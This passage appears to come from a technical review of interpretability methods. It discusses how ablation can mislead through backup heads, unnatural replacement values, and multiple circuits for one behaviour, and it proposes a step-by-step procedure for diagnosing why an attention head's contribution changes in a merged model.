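$$\text{growth}_u=\mathcal E(u\mid S\text{ removed})-\mathcal E(u),$$

where $\mathcal E$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output probabilities. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

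Compensation can also come from a part that becomes less active. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the correct answer's score and a later unit always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found many such opposing units in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of the 81 units tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal they received, and 52 of those opposed it. Ahmad et al. had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. A merge that halves a signal would presumably weaken the opposition to it too, so the output would change less than the damaged unit's own contribution does.

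### The replacement value can decide the answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the original 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their values barely varied between questions (a typical deviation of 0.12 around values of about 2.5), so zeroing them removed a constant the model relied on, not information about any particular city. The random control could not reveal this because it tested only whether these neurons mattered more than others.

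Ahmad and colleagues put replacement values on a common scale. Take two prompts with opposite answers, on which a unit outputs $a$ and $a'$, and let $m$ be the midpoint. Replacing $a$ with the value $v$ has strength

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The unit's normal value gives $\lambda=1$, the midpoint gives 0, and the value from the other prompt gives −1. For a unit that outputs 2.6 on one prompt and 2.4 on the other, zeroing gives $\lambda=-25$. This is far outside the unit's natural range, so a large effect is only weak evidence of what the unit normally does.

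### Removing more than the component

In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied convolutional networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of genome. The networks' normalization layers computed averages over the whole sequence, which gave each position a summary of all the others. Each block for combining distant positions also contained normalization layers, so ablating the blocks removed part of this summary too.

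On simulated genomes, ablating the blocks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points. A network trained from scratch without them lost only 4.2 points, because it could get the summary from its other normalization layers. By that comparison, ablation overstated the blocks' contribution by a factor of 8.3 on simulated genomes and 16.1 on real human genomes. In a separate comparison at one level of difficulty, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3 for networks without sequence-wide averages at run time, so ordinary compensation explains little of the gap.

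Transformers normalize each token separately, so this error does not affect them. But a transplant in a transformer can also change more than one component. In Gemma-3-1B, for example, replacing the weights for the shared keys and values changes all four heads in a layer.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A *circuit* is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and a network may have several circuits for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that different circuits in the same small network could each reproduce its behaviour without error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extends the finding to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

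Yavuz tested this on small groups of neurons. For a riddle whose answer is "Scar", copying in 12 neurons' values from a question about the main character of *The Lion King* changed the model's answer to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this and similar riddles. In some riddles where copying the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This happened in 3 of 10 such riddles for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model.

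Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a similar result in the heads of Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They used two rules to select heads that respond strongly to the token marking the start of a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Yet ablating either set raised the loss on the next few tokens more than ablating random heads did, by 1.70 for one set and 2.40 for the other. With the 13 shared heads excluded, ablating what remained of either set still raised the loss on predicting line breaks, by 6.58 and 1.68, but only one of the remainders clearly affected the tokens after the start.

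Cosine similarity was a poor indicator of what the heads did. One group of heads responded to text starts and line breaks in nearly the same way, with a cosine of about 0.9, but random sets of the same size and depth reached 0.82 to 0.86. Ablation did distinguish the group from random sets. Ablating the group raised the line-break loss by 5.79 less than ablating random heads did on one body of text, and by 0.53 more on another.

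A circuit may also describe only one example of a task, or be needed for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures both problems on six tasks and five language models. *Consistency* is how much of the circuit for a single example recurs in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit instead of another task's.

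| Parts in the circuit | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The larger circuits passed the usual control, since ablating them generally hurt performance more than ablating random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks. But ablating another task's circuit hurt about as much as ablating the task's own. The search method also affected which components were found. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either), compared with 0.56 for circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

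Some of the heads that recur in the Gemma masks might likewise be ones that every task needs.

### A procedure for one head in a merged model

Combining the tests can show why a head's contribution has changed in a merged model. The procedure below is a proposal based on the methods above, not an established standard.

This test needs the base model, the specialist and the merge, and a head that matters in the specialist. The prompts should be ones the specialist answers correctly. For a classifier, a suitable score is the correct label's logit minus the highest wrong-label logit, as in the forced-choice test suggested earlier for Gemma.

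1. Run all three models on the same text and record the head's output. Subtract the base model's output from the other two, then compare the direction and length of what remains. Otherwise the part that all three share could hide the difference.
2. Ablate the head in the specialist and in the merged model, using its outputs on other prompts from the same task. Repeat with its mean output.
3. Restore the specialist's weights. Calculate what the head would output with the specialist's weights and the merged model's incoming hidden states, and put that output into the merged run. This avoids changing heads that share keys and values with it.
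4. Restore the specialist's inputs. Calculate the output from the merged weights and the specialist's incoming hidden states, again changing nothing else.
5. Restore both, which is the same as copying the head's output from the specialist.

A small model shows what each fault would look like. Let the score be

$$y=r\,w\,x+u-2,$$

where $x$ is the head's input, $w$ its weight, $r$ the strength with which later layers read its output, and $u$ another head's contribution. A positive score means a correct answer. In the specialist, $w=x=2$, $r=1$ and $u=0$, so the head outputs 4 and the score is 2. Ablating the head (here to zero) lowers the score to −2. Each row of the table changes the merged model in a different way.

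| What changed in the merge | Head's output | Score | Head ablated | Weights restored | Inputs restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage inside the head ($w=0.5$) | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Damaged inputs ($x=0.5$) | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Failed readout ($r=0.25$) | 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Another head took over ($w=0.5$, $u=3$) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

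Weights and inputs can also fail together. If $w$ and $x$ both fall to 1, restoring just one of them raises the score from −1 to 0, so both must be restored to make it positive.

A failed readout is easy to confuse with a fault in another head. If the readout works but $u$ falls to −3, the score is again −1, and restoring this head again changes nothing. Ablation distinguishes the two cases, because removing the head lowers the score by only 1 if the readout has failed, but by 4, as in the specialist, if the fault is elsewhere. In a real network, a further check is to copy the specialist's whole hidden state into the merged model just after the head's layer, at every position in the text. If the model still fails, the fault lies in later layers. A probe can't replace this check, because it can find the information in the hidden state in either case.

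When another head seems to have taken over the original head's role after a merge, ablating the other head should hurt the merged model more than it hurts the specialist. The other head may already have been a backup before the merge. Researchers can test this by ablating the original head in the specialist and checking whether the other head's effect grows, as in the method of Gong and colleagues.

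If restoring the weights works, there are two possible reasons. In an equal merge of a classifier and a refusal model, the head's weights are $\theta_0+\tfrac12\tau_c+\tfrac12\tau_r$. Restoring the classifier's weights both returns $\tau_c$ to full strength and removes $\tau_r$. Two more transplants separate these changes. If $\theta_0+\tfrac12\tau_c$ restores the score, removing the refusal update was enough. If $\theta_0+\tau_c+\tfrac12\tau_r$ restores it, returning the classifier update to full strength was enough. If neither does, both changes are necessary. These transplants change only one head's weights, while the cross-term erasure described earlier removes an interaction from the hidden state of the whole model.

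### Controls and repeated searches

Every result needs a comparison with other heads, matched for depth and for the size of their outputs. In a large model, a researcher could draw 30 random heads, about as many comparisons as Jiang and Zhang used. Gemma-3-1B has only 104 heads, so a researcher could test them all and see where the chosen head ranks. Running the same ablations on an unrelated task would show whether the head is specific to the skill. Another useful control for the transplants is adding a random vector with the same norm as the change the transplant made to the head's output.

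The choice of head also needs checking, because the search for the Gemma masks produced different masks for nearly identical models. A random mask of 76 out of 104 heads has a 73% chance of including any given head. If ten searches produced unrelated masks of that size, four or five heads would still appear in all ten. With twenty searches, the expected number falls to about 0.2. A second search method and a separate set of prompts for the final tests would give further protection.

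A single head may have too little effect to measure. The Gemma classifier, for example, kept its performance with 28 heads ablated at once. The same steps work on a group of heads, although restoring a group can leave it unclear which head caused the problem.

Researchers also need to test the procedure on faults they have planted. They could make three copies of a working specialist, then halve the fine-tuning change in one head of the first copy, weaken the components that feed that head in the second, and alter the layers that read its output in the third. If the procedure can't distinguish these copies, its diagnosis of a real merge would be unreliable.
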